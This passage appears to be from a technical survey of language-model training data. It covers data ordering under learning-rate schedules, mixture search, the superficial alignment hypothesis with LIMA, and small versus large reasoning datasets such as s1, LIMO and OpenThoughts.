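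But these arguments depend on the learning rate staying high enough for the late data to have an effect. If it falls to zero, the first factor in Bergsma and colleagues' formula does too, and the last batches hardly change the model. The best place for the highest-quality data is then somewhat before the end.

### Tests of early and late placement

Bergsma and colleagues tested this directly by training models of 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, 5 billion of which came from a mix rich in code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code-rich text in a different tenth of training, and then measured the loss on similar text the models hadn't seen.

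They compared the results with a curve they got by training a model on evenly mixed data and then testing the finished model on its own training batches, in the order it had read them. The curve dips at the part of training that the model retained best. Under all three schedules, the best place for the code was where the curve was lowest. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, and the best place was before that drop. When the learning rate fell steadily to zero, the lowest point came slightly before the end. *Straight to Zero* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, had warned that the very end might be the wrong place for the best data under such a schedule.

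The experiment changes only the position of the data, so it is good evidence that position matters. But the "high-quality" data was code and the model was tested on code, so the experiment tests how well a model retains a specialty, not whether generally better prose should come last.

The group found a similar pattern when they continued training a 3.9-billion-parameter model for another 18 billion tokens. Placing 1.3 billion tokens of maths-heavy text halfway through gave a slightly lower loss on mathematics than placing it at the end, at all three learning rates they tried. At the highest learning rate, even the better placement left the model worse than before the extra training.

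They also suggest an explanation for a result from Llama 3. Meta's developers finished pretraining on examples from two maths benchmarks' training sets, which greatly improved the 8-billion-parameter model but not the 405-billion-parameter one. Meta suggested that the larger model was already good enough not to need such examples. Bergsma and colleagues point out that its final phase covered only 40 million tokens, in batches of 16 million. That is about three steps, at a learning rate that was already tiny and falling to zero, so the model could have learned very little from the examples. Neither group's evidence rules out the other's explanation.

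Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, object to the common practice of saving the best text for the end of training, when the learning rate is lowest. They sorted 30 billion tokens from lowest to highest DCLM score and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on them in that order. With a constant learning rate, sorting gave a clearly lower loss on good held-out text than random order. This advantage was smaller when the learning rate decayed for longer or to a lower value. They think this explains the modest gains in earlier work on data order, such as *Beyond Random Sampling*, in which Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained over 200 models on texts arranged from easy to hard.

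Removing the learning-rate decay on its own would leave the noise in, so Luo and colleagues kept the rate constant and averaged the weights of the last six saved versions of the model. This cancels some of the noise without shrinking the steps. They tried it in a midtraining setup, with a large ordinary collection followed by a smaller, better one. The table gives average benchmark scores. For the sorted runs, they arranged the data from both collections together from worst to best.

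| Learning rate | Random order within each phase | Sorted throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Decays near the end | 47.49 | 48.01 |
| Constant, with averaging | 47.71 | 48.69 |

Sorting added about half a point with decay and a full point without it. Averaging alone added only 0.2, so most of the total 1.2-point gain came from sorting or from using the two together. Sorting only the second phase gave no gain. A milder decay, to about a third of the peak, also worked well with sorted data, and with averaging added, it beat standard practice by around 1.7 points. These are modest differences on a small model, and some benchmark scores rose while others fell.

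*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar interaction. It compares cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules, each with and without extra curated data in the final 10% of training. The curated data helped under warmup-stable-decay, giving the best score of the four runs (38.10), but slightly lowered the score under the cosine schedule. The developers suspect that the cosine schedule's learning rate was by then too low for the model to adjust to the change in data, but they hadn't yet tested this.

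*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports the largest comparison so far, with over 250 runs. For the main experiments, the researchers took a 630-million-parameter model already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and trained it on 21 billion more. They fixed the share of mathematics in these additional tokens and varied when it appeared. If the share is 10%, for example, the last 10% of this additional training can be pure mathematics, or the last 20% can be half mathematics and half web text.

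Starting the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout these 21 billion tokens, but pure mathematics at the end was best when the rate stayed constant. These results held for different amounts of mathematics and for a mixture-of-experts model. Under both learning-rate schedules, concentrating the mathematics at the end generally raised the loss on web text.

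The researchers then kept the order fixed and varied when the learning rate began to decay. In all 19 sets of runs, the best schedule introduced the mathematics while the learning rate was at its peak and lowered the rate only in the last 10–40% of the period that contained mathematics. This beat both a constant rate and a decay that began when the mathematics did. The model could take large steps on the good data and still had time to average out the noise. The models were small and the tests measured loss on mathematics, not problem-solving, but this is the strongest evidence on timing because the result held across so many runs.

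Zhu and colleagues developed a related recipe that changes the batch size. A smaller batch produces more updates from the same text, so they lowered the batch size when the good data arrived, kept it low for a while, then raised it at the end to reduce noise. On a 15-billion-parameter model midtrained on 108 billion tokens, this schedule scored 1.7 points higher on average than warmup-stable-decay and 3.0 points higher than cosine decay. Their theory also predicts that in some cases the position of the good data makes no difference if the batch size adjusts to its quality. So placing good data late may help partly because developers haven't adapted the training schedule to the data.

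Some developers have dropped the decay. Loopie's learning rate stayed constant through its second stage, and Gao and colleagues cite Luo and colleagues' results as a reason. Later training may make this less risky. Decay usually gives a lower pretraining loss, but Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that models with 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after SFT if pretraining had ended without it. A developer who judges schedules by the base model alone could pick one that leads to a worse model after SFT.

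Together, the experiments support saving scarce, specialised text for late in pretraining, but not for the last few steps if the learning rate ends near zero. They don't show that every valuable kind of data should come late, and some developers start including reasoning examples much earlier.

### Choosing the mixture

Developers also have to decide how much of each kind of text to include in the late phase, and a mixture that raises some scores can lower others. In *Decouple Searching from Training* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a uniform mixture averaged 59.0 on general benchmarks, 18.3 on code and 9.6 on mathematics. A mixture based on rules of thumb raised code to 24.6 and mathematics to 14.2, but lowered the general score to 58.1.

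With seven data sources, there are far too many possible mixtures to train a model on each and compare them, so developers usually run many small trials. Very short trials can mislead, because a model trained on 2 billion tokens may not yet do well enough on code or mathematics for developers to tell which mixture is better.

Li and colleagues' method, DeMix, replaces most of the trials with averages of existing models:

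1. Train one base model on 50 billion tokens of general text.
2. Make seven copies and train each on a different source, with general text as half of the data. These are the component models.
3. To estimate the effect of a mixture, average the components' weights in the same proportions. A mixture of 50% web text, 30% mathematics and 20% code becomes a model whose every weight is 0.5 times the web model's, plus 0.3 times the maths model's, plus 0.2 times the code model's.
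4. Run benchmarks on 64 such averaged models, and fit a statistical model that predicts a mixture's ranking from its proportions.
5. Use the predictions to choose 32 promising mixtures, test those in the same way, and then test 16 more.
6. Average the 128 mixtures with the best predicted rankings to get the final recipe.

Averaging works only if the component models have stayed close to one another. They all start from the same base model, and Li and colleagues found that further training changes the weights by about 10%. Changes this small roughly add up, so averaging two models approximates training one model on both sources. The method is therefore better suited to choosing data for an existing model, as in midtraining, than to choosing the first data a new model is trained on.

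To check the estimates, Li and colleagues trained 96 models on random mixtures, each for 50 billion tokens, and compared their actual ranking with the predicted one. A rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. With 30 billion tokens per component, DeMix reached 0.81 using about 211 billion tokens in total. Conventional small trials reached 0.53 with a similar total, and required 1,344 billion tokens to reach 0.82.

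DeMix is better at rejecting poor mixtures than at ranking good ones. Among the best quarter of the 96 models, the correlation was only 0.59, and on general benchmarks it was zero. DeMix also can't compare different orders of the same data, because an averaged model doesn't reflect which source came first. It might also miss the harm from repeating data. A component trained on 30 billion tokens gets only 15 billion from its own source, so a mixture could score well in the search even if a much longer run would have to repeat a small source many times.

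## Why a thousand examples can turn a base model into an assistant

A base model continues text instead of answering questions, and SFT can change this with very little data. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens, without any RL. Olmo 3's SFT set has 2,250 times as many demonstrations and, by the estimates above, at least 12,000 times as many tokens.

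### The LIMA experiment

Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts answered in the consistent style of a helpful assistant. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum. They wrote another 200 examples themselves and adapted 50 from an older collection of language tasks. They kept only highly rated Stack Exchange answers and dropped any that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers.

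Training ran for 15 epochs. As with InstructGPT, the model's answers kept improving after it began to overfit, so the researchers used its answers to 50 held-out prompts to pick a version from between the fifth and tenth epochs. That version had seen each of its 1,000 training examples five to ten times.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RL. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. A comparison between models with the same base is more informative about data. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the same 65-billion-parameter model on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, and the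 workers tended to prefer LIMA.

The paper's explanation is the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (here, the training that follows) teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model is trained on forum arguments, exam papers and help pages, and it can continue any of them. If the hypothesis is right, SFT only has to make it always respond in the style of a help page, and a small set of examples should be enough.

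A small follow-up experiment gives the hypothesis some of its best support. The original 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, and the model trained on them failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten live conversations. The researchers then added 30 dialogues to the training set and retrained from the base model. Failures fell to 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples seem far too few to teach conversation from scratch, although ten conversations are a small test.

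Zhou and colleagues admitted that LIMA was "not as robust as product-grade models", because an unlucky random choice of words or an adversarial prompt could often lead to a weak answer. The test also resembled the training data in some ways. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves, and they acknowledged "significant contact" between the group who wrote these and the group who wrote training prompts. Of 50 test prompts they examined closely, 43 had a training example in a related format. LIMA failed on 12% of those 50 prompts, and on 20% of a set of 20 prompts that had no such training example.

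### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out which features of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model on different datasets and had GPT-3.5 grade its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples in each dataset, the model trained on filtered Stack Exchange data scored about half a point higher than the one trained on unfiltered data. It also scored higher than the one trained on wikiHow, where the answers are just as polished but every prompt is a "how to" question. Increasing the number of filtered examples up to sixteenfold made no difference.

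These tests vary quantity and quality separately, which the InstructGPT and Llama 2 comparisons did not. They support the view that, past a couple of thousand examples, improving the data helps more than adding more of the same kind. But helpfulness grades may not show whether a model has improved at mathematics or programming.

Other researchers soon tried to choose small sets automatically. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, introduced DEITA, which selects a few thousand examples from a pool of 300,000. They had ChatGPT rewrite each of 2,000 sample instructions five times, making it more complex each time, and then score all six versions side by side. They trained a small model to predict these scores and, in a similar way, another to predict the quality of answers. DEITA ranks the pool by the product of the two scores and works down the list, skipping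 examples too similar to those already chosen.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores conversations about writing, reasoning, mathematics and code, training on 3,000 examples chosen this way produced about the same score as training on all 300,000. Selecting more examples raised the score at first but eventually lowered it. The table shows results for one 13-billion-parameter base model.

| Training set | Examples | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
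|---|---|---|
| LIMA's set | 1,000 | 4.29 |
| Random selection from the pool | 6,000 | 5.84 |
| DEITA's selection | 6,000 | 6.46 |

On MT-Bench, LIMA's carefully chosen set did much worse than a random selection six times its size. The two sets also came from different sources, and MT-Bench tests conversations of several turns, which LIMA's original examples don't include. Still, how well a thousand good examples work depends on which abilities the benchmark covers.

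Selecting examples by length, a much simpler method, also worked surprisingly well. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers in 46.3% of cases and those of a LIMA-trained model in 28.3%. A bias toward long answers can't explain this result, because the two models wrote answers of similar length. LIMA's training answers were more than twice as long as the selected Alpaca answers. On a 13-billion-parameter model, however, the longest Alpaca examples did not beat LIMA's.

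Human judges, told to disregard length, preferred a model trained on Alpaca's 1,000 longest examples to one trained on all 52,000, with a win rate of 71%. Since the full set includes those 1,000, the other 51,000 apparently made the answers worse, perhaps by teaching the model to be brief. This fits the idea that SFT mainly sets a style. It also suggests that LIMA beat Alpaca partly because Alpaca's typical answer is so short, and that careful curation may have mattered less than it seemed. GPT-3.5 had rated the quality of most of the long examples at only 3.5 out of 5, below the 4.5 that an earlier project required when it filtered Alpaca.

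### Style levels off early while accuracy keeps rising

Most of this evidence comes from people or models judging whole answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used benchmarks with more objective scores instead. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. The scores roughly followed a power law:

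P = a · D^(1/b)

P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, a is about 19.5 and b about 7.7. The curve gives 36% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500, so each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by 1.35. The trend must end before about 280,000 examples, where the formula would pass 100%. Other tasks gained much less. In coding, the same model's curve rises from 33% at 100 examples to 40% at 10,000.

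GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type of error. On both mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. The effect of the first hundred examples therefore largely fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the later improvement in reasoning does not.

A direct comparison with LIMA supports the same point. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems with worked solutions. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the maths-trained model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's in 84.4% of cases and the maths-trained model's in 0.24%. GPT-4o evidently favoured a chatty style even when the answer was wrong.

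This doesn't happen on every task. On multi-step factual questions, the judge preferred the model trained for the task, which was also more accurate. It also doesn't discredit LIMA's original results, which came from human judges and mostly open-ended prompts, where style matters more. But it does mean a high preference rating is weak evidence of mathematical ability.

Every run lasted three epochs, so larger datasets also meant longer training. Judging by the batch sizes, the Llama 3 model had about 150 updates with 100 maths examples, 375 with 1,000 and 1,400 with 7,500. Some of the improvement in the rising curves may therefore have come from additional updates rather than new problems. Training longer on the small sets, as Zhou and colleagues did, would have helped to separate the two effects.

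The same experiments are also evidence that quality can replace quantity. To improve scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows simple rules such as "do not use commas", the researchers tried two datasets. Dolly has 15,000 general requests, while Conifer has 5,000 harder ones with many explicit constraints. According to the fitted curves for Llama 3, about 200 Conifer examples raise the score as much as all 15,000 from Dolly. Much of Conifer's advantage comes from its resemblance to the test, though the researchers call it the better dataset.

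Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, separated style from ability by retraining only the final layer of Llama 2 base models to imitate Meta's finished chat models. The final layer turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token, so retraining it can change which words the model chooses but not how earlier layers process the question. The retrained models matched the chat models' safety scores but recovered, on average, only 58% of their gains on the math benchmark GSM8K.

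In one of their examples, a customer buys pastries by the dozen, for $204, $160 and $330. The base model just added up the prices per dozen. The model with a retrained final layer set out the calculation step by step and got all three amounts right, but wrongly added them up to $894. The chat model used much the same layout and reached the correct total, $694.

*Represented but misread* (2026) also reports that post-training left models' representation of a text largely intact, as the hypothesis predicts, but altered weights in the early layers that affect how a question draws on the text, which substantially affected the quality of the models' judgments. "Superficial" may therefore fairly describe what some SFT achieves, but not all the changes it makes to the network.

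### Measuring what a base model still needs

Part of the disagreement comes from the hypothesis itself, which doesn't define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a quantity of information. Their definition has four steps:

1. A task T consists of a range of possible inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. For GSM8K, the inputs are word problems, and an output scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
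2. A program's score on the task is its average over those inputs.
3. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches it: C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.
4. The complexity given a model, C(T, δ | θ), is the same except that the program may also use a model with weights θ, and these weights don't count towards its length.

A program that solved most word problems without a language model would presumably be very long, because it would need to handle English as well as arithmetic. A program that can call a pretrained model may need only a few lines. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks require a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

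Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones that worked. Some programs put a few examples in the prompt, some fine-tuned the model on a small dataset, and some added a small set of trained weights, called an adapter. The length of each program includes its Python script and any examples or weights it contains, but not standard software libraries.

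The examples take few bits to store because the model itself compresses them. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. A worked solution in familiar language therefore adds few bits to the program, far fewer than a string of surprising facts would.

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 solved 72.2% of GSM8K problems with a program of just 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes. None of the pretrained models tested scored above 29.6% without help. The script takes up at least 2,080 of those bits, which leaves under 300 bytes for everything else. This version of Olmo 3 came from the end of the first pretraining phase, before midtraining, so the instructions and reasoning traces in the midtraining data can't explain the result. This is strong evidence that the model could already do most of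 this mathematics and needed only a small prompt to apply it.

The same model reached 78.4% with a program of about 151 kilobytes, some 275 times as much information for six more points, and even the longest programs hardly improved on that score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this result to respond to Raghavendra and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because the complexity of a task depends on the target score. A base model can need only a few hundred bytes of information to reach a good result but far more to reach an excellent one.

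They also object to Chen and colleagues' test, in which retraining only the final layer gave low scores for the length of the program. They see no reason why an ability should count as already present only if retraining that layer can bring it out.

Before post-training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. By this measure, post-training cut the information needed for top performance by a factor of about 500 on GSM8K and 2,500 on IFEval. As far as these methods could detect, it also raised the best achievable score, rather than only making existing performance easier to reach. SmolLM3's best result on GSM8K rose from 58.4% to 82.8%.

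The estimates are upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist that nobody has found. If the researchers missed short programs for the pretrained models, the true reduction from post-training is smaller than estimated. A more serious problem is that the post-training data for both models included material from the training sets for GSM8K and IFEval. A model already trained on such material needs little further information to do well on the corresponding test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect, and they ran two other tasks, translation and logical inference, to help separate it out.

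A short program also doesn't always mean a small dataset. The length of an adapter program includes the finished weights but not the examples used to train them, which could number 395,000 for mathematics. Similarly, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap, but training so few parameters doesn't necessarily take few examples. The post-training that reduced complexity so sharply also used a lot of data. For SmolLM3, it took 37.5 billion unique tokens, which must include what Hugging Face calls reasoning midtraining. The 545-byte program is better evidence for small datasets, because those 545 bytes contain everything the program adds to the model.

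### Where small sets run out

Why would a few examples be enough for some abilities and not others? Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a mathematical account. They measure how much useful information training puts into a model by adding up, over all n training examples,

(loss on the example when the model first sees it) − (average loss of the finished model on new examples).

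Suppose two models each start with a loss of 10 bits per answer and end at 2 (the numbers are invented). The first model's loss falls to 2 after one example, so its loss above that final level sums to 8 bits, however many examples follow. The second model's loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples, so the sum is about 4,000 bits. The two models may have the same accuracy as each other before and after training, but training elicited an ability the first model already had, while the second had to learn it.

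One example can have a large effect because it may rule out many possibilities at once. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a base model might reasonably continue with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". It can produce all three, and a single demonstration indicates which is wanted. An example that eliminates all but one of m equally likely rules for how to respond removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty. *Bits That Count*, which applies the same measure to language models, reports that a few bits in a single example can often be enough for a model to reach much of its maximum performance when it already has the ability.

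A task made up of many unrelated parts is different because the model needs at least one example of each. If each example is drawn at random from n equally common parts, the model needs on average n × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) examples, or roughly n log n, to see every part. That is about 520 examples for 100 parts and 7,500 for 1,000. Donoway and colleagues present these as simplified illustrations, and real skills overlap more. But they may explain why formatting, which is the same in every answer, levels off so early in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, while accuracy on varied problems keeps improving.

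New facts are the clearest case of unrelated parts, since knowing one rarely helps with the next. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended, such as Miley Cyrus having the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. For each event, they wrote a direct question and a second that required another step, such as naming the singer's father. Some models had already trained on 2,700 older questions, many of them multi-step and none about the news events.

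| Llama 3 8B model | Direct questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8% | 12% |
| Base model, then SFT on the events | 65% | 37% |
| Trained on older questions | 32% | 27% |
| Trained on older questions, then SFT on the events | 81% | 55% |
| Trained on older questions, with the event in the prompt | 86% | 71% |

SFT did add new knowledge, which contradicts the strictest reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis. But it took a separate example for each event, and the better model still missed 19% of the direct questions, even though those exact questions were in the training data. Many of the remaining errors were hallucinations about the events. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites other work in which forcing new knowledge into a model during SFT made hallucinations worse. It is therefore usually better to include facts in pretraining,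 where many documents repeat them, or to supply them in the prompt. The 2,700 older questions helped in another way, by making the model better at using facts it had just received.

A model also needs examples covering many kinds of unsafe request to learn when to refuse, even though this may require only shallow changes to the network. LIMA's training set had 13 full or partial refusals. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worst when that intent was implicit. Chen and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on LIMA's data gave harmful responses to 84% of dangerous requests, compared with 66% for the base model. Yet changing only the final layer brought the rate down to zero.

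Small datasets have also produced striking reasoning results in experiments such as s1 and LIMO, and some researchers interpret these the same way. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that 1,000 examples only teach a model to write out reasoning it could already do, and that pretraining sets the ceiling for every later stage. The first claim fits the evidence on GSM8K, but the second is too strong. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough demonstrations may pass on behaviour the model would not have produced by itself, and that both SFT and RL can either elicit existing abilities or teach new ones.

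Elicitation is therefore a good explanation for how a thousand examples can give a base model the manner of an assistant, and how a very short prompt can more than double its score in elementary mathematics. The later stage needs less data because the model has already learned most of what it needs during pretraining. The explanation is weaker for excellent scores than for good ones, and it doesn't cover facts the model has never seen. An assistant for the public also has to deal with rare requests, hostile users and many specialised subjects. Each of these may need only a few examples, but together they can add up to a very large dataset.

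## Small and large datasets for teaching reasoning

Reasoning is a harder test for small datasets than conversation, because an answer can have the right style and still be wrong. Developers usually teach reasoning by training a student model on a teacher model's reasoning traces (chains of thought with their final answers). In 2025, two teams reported that about a thousand traces could turn an ordinary assistant model into a strong reasoner. Two other teams kept getting better results as they added hundreds of thousands of traces.

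### How s1 went from 59,000 problems to 1,000

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 problems from 16 sources. Over half were maths problems from websites, and others came from science olympiads, admission tests and Stanford's doctoral exams in probability. Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model, wrote a trace for each problem. The researchers then narrowed the collection in three steps:

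1. Quality: they dropped problems for which the request to Gemini had failed, and those with faulty formatting, such as references to missing images. This left 51,581.
2. Difficulty: they removed every problem that either of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, could solve. This left 24,496.
3. Diversity: a language model sorted the problems into fields such as geometry and combinatorics. The researchers repeatedly picked a field at random and drew one problem from it, favouring longer traces because harder problems presumably need more thought.

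The final set covers 50 fields. It includes 384 problems that skipped the last two steps because the researchers trusted their sources. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the traces correct, but the researchers accepted wrong answers because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning.

They used this set to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model already trained to follow instructions. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Adding "Wait" whenever the model was about to end its reasoning raised the score to 56.7%, but that technique changes how people run the model rather than what it learned from the data.

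To test the selection, the researchers trained the same model on four other sets. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the difference from the selected thousand examples, in percentage points. MATH500 has 500 generally easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | −27 to −3 | −4.8 to 0.0 | −12.6 to 2.5 |
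| 1,000 spread evenly across fields | −40 to −10 | −4.0 to 0.2 | −10.1 to 5.1 |
| 1,000 with the longest traces | −37 to 0 | −5.0 to −0.2 | −5.1 to 10.1 |
| All 59,000 | −13 to 20 | −2.6 to 2.2 | −6.6 to 8.6 |

The evidence for careful selection comes mostly from 30 AIME problems. The model trained on the selected set solved 15, compared with 11 (36.7%) for the random set and 8 (26.7%) for the evenly spread set. On GPQA, no confidence interval for the difference from the selected set excludes zero, and training on the thousand longest traces gave a slightly higher score than the selected set did (59.6% against 57.6%).

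The model trained on the full set scored 53.3% on AIME, one problem more than the model trained on the selected thousand. Its training took 394 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) instead of 7. Selecting the data therefore made training much more efficient, but the experiment doesn't show that more data hurts, or even that it is useless, since the interval allows for a gain of up to 20 points. The selection also reduced computation only during training. Gemini had to write traces for the whole collection, and the two Qwen models had to attempt the problems, before anyone could choose the best thousand.

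### LIMO and its larger rivals

For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) selected their data even more strictly. They started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a small maths model could solve in a few attempts. They then kept only those that much stronger models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, rarely solved. After they balanced the topics, 817 problems remained. People and several models supplied the solutions. The researchers discarded solutions with wrong answers and preferred those that were well organised, with full explanations of the difficult steps and frequent checks of the results.

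They trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%, and its average over ten benchmarks from 49.9% to 72.8%. (The untrained model had scored 26.7% on AIME in the s1 tests, so a difference of a few points between the two projects means little.)

They also trained copies of the model on two much larger datasets, and both did worse:

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | Average of ten benchmarks |
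|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5 | 49.9 |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | 32.3 |
| OpenThoughts, first version | 114,000 | 50.2 | 58.3 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 72.8 |

The NuminaMath result probably has more to do with the dataset's short solutions than with its number of examples. To test this, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on about 20,000 problems, once with NuminaMath's short human solutions and once with the same number of long traces from a teacher model. The human solutions left its AIME score at 14.0%, about where it started, while the long traces raised it to 66.0%.

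OpenThoughts is a fairer comparison because DeepSeek-R1 generated its traces. But training on it lowered the model's scores on four of the ten benchmarks, including elementary school maths in Chinese (from 56.7% to 39.0%). The model's AIME score tripled, so something other than reasoning ability, such as the format of its answers or the change of language, may have lowered its average. Ye and colleagues gave no confidence intervals, so it is also unclear how much of LIMO's seven-point lead on AIME is noise.

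Qwen1.5, an earlier model of the same size, reached only 10.0% on AIME after training on the same 817 examples. Its developers had pretrained it on less mathematical text, and that text was of lower quality. This result fits the view that a small dataset elicits abilities the model already gained in pretraining, and it means that 817 examples are enough only for some models.

### Gains from hundreds of thousands of traces

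Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, designed a later dataset, OpenThoughts3, through more than 1,000 controlled experiments. In each, they changed one step in building the dataset, produced 31,600 traces, and trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on them. They judged each result by the average score on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. They usually carried the best choice at each step forward to the next, but sometimes chose a slightly worse option that would be easier to scale up.

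They then used the finished recipe to make 1.2 million traces: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. Training on these raised the model's score on AIME 2025, which they had not used to design the recipe, from 8.0% to 53.3%. Its average over twelve benchmarks rose from 24.0% to 55.3%.

The dataset could grow so large partly because the teacher answered each question up to 16 times. With the number of traces fixed, collecting several answers per question made little difference. In the science experiments without deduplication, the average score was 35.7 with 16 answers per question and 35.5 with one. Repeated answers helped by providing many more traces without requiring more good questions. If every question had 16 answers, the 1.2 million traces would cover only 75,000 questions.

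Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found a similar result with far fewer problems. They compared training on 500 maths problems, with 128 attempts at each, to training on 16,000 problems, with four attempts at each, keeping only the correct attempts. Four base models reached nearly the same average accuracy with either set. All the problems came from one collection, so a random 500 probably represented the rest well. A set covering many subjects might need more.

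*NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of dataset size more directly. They drew questions on many subjects from a pool of 2.8 million, had DeepSeek-R1 answer them, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on random samples of increasing size. They also trained it on the s1 and LIMO data, using DeepSeek-R1's traces for both. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are broad tests of knowledge and reasoning.

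| Training set | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 21.9 |
| LIMO (817) | 34.0 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 23.9 |
| s1 (1,000) | 36.9 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 27.2 |
| Random 1,000 | 37.1 | 57.8 | 56.6 | 27.3 |
| Random 10,000 | 37.6 | 61.3 | 57.8 | 28.8 |
| Random 100,000 | 42.5 | 67.5 | 59.8 | 31.2 |
| Random 500,000 | 48.3 | 72.3 | 61.9 | 31.3 |

A random thousand examples did about as well as s1's carefully chosen thousand and better than LIMO's 817. On three of the four tests, scores were still clearly rising at 500,000 examples, while scores on SuperGPQA had almost stopped rising by 100,000. On GPQA, the first thousand examples added 8 points and the next 499,000 added 11, a larger gain in total but a far smaller one per example.

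Selecting examples still helped. With 10,000 examples, Li and colleagues got the best average results by choosing questions on which DeepSeek-R1 and a model without long reasoning gave different answers. But results with this method barely improved between 100,000 and 500,000 examples, by which point random selection did better. Choosing traces that used a variety of reasoning strategies still helped at the largest size, where the trained model scored 75.4% on MATH500.

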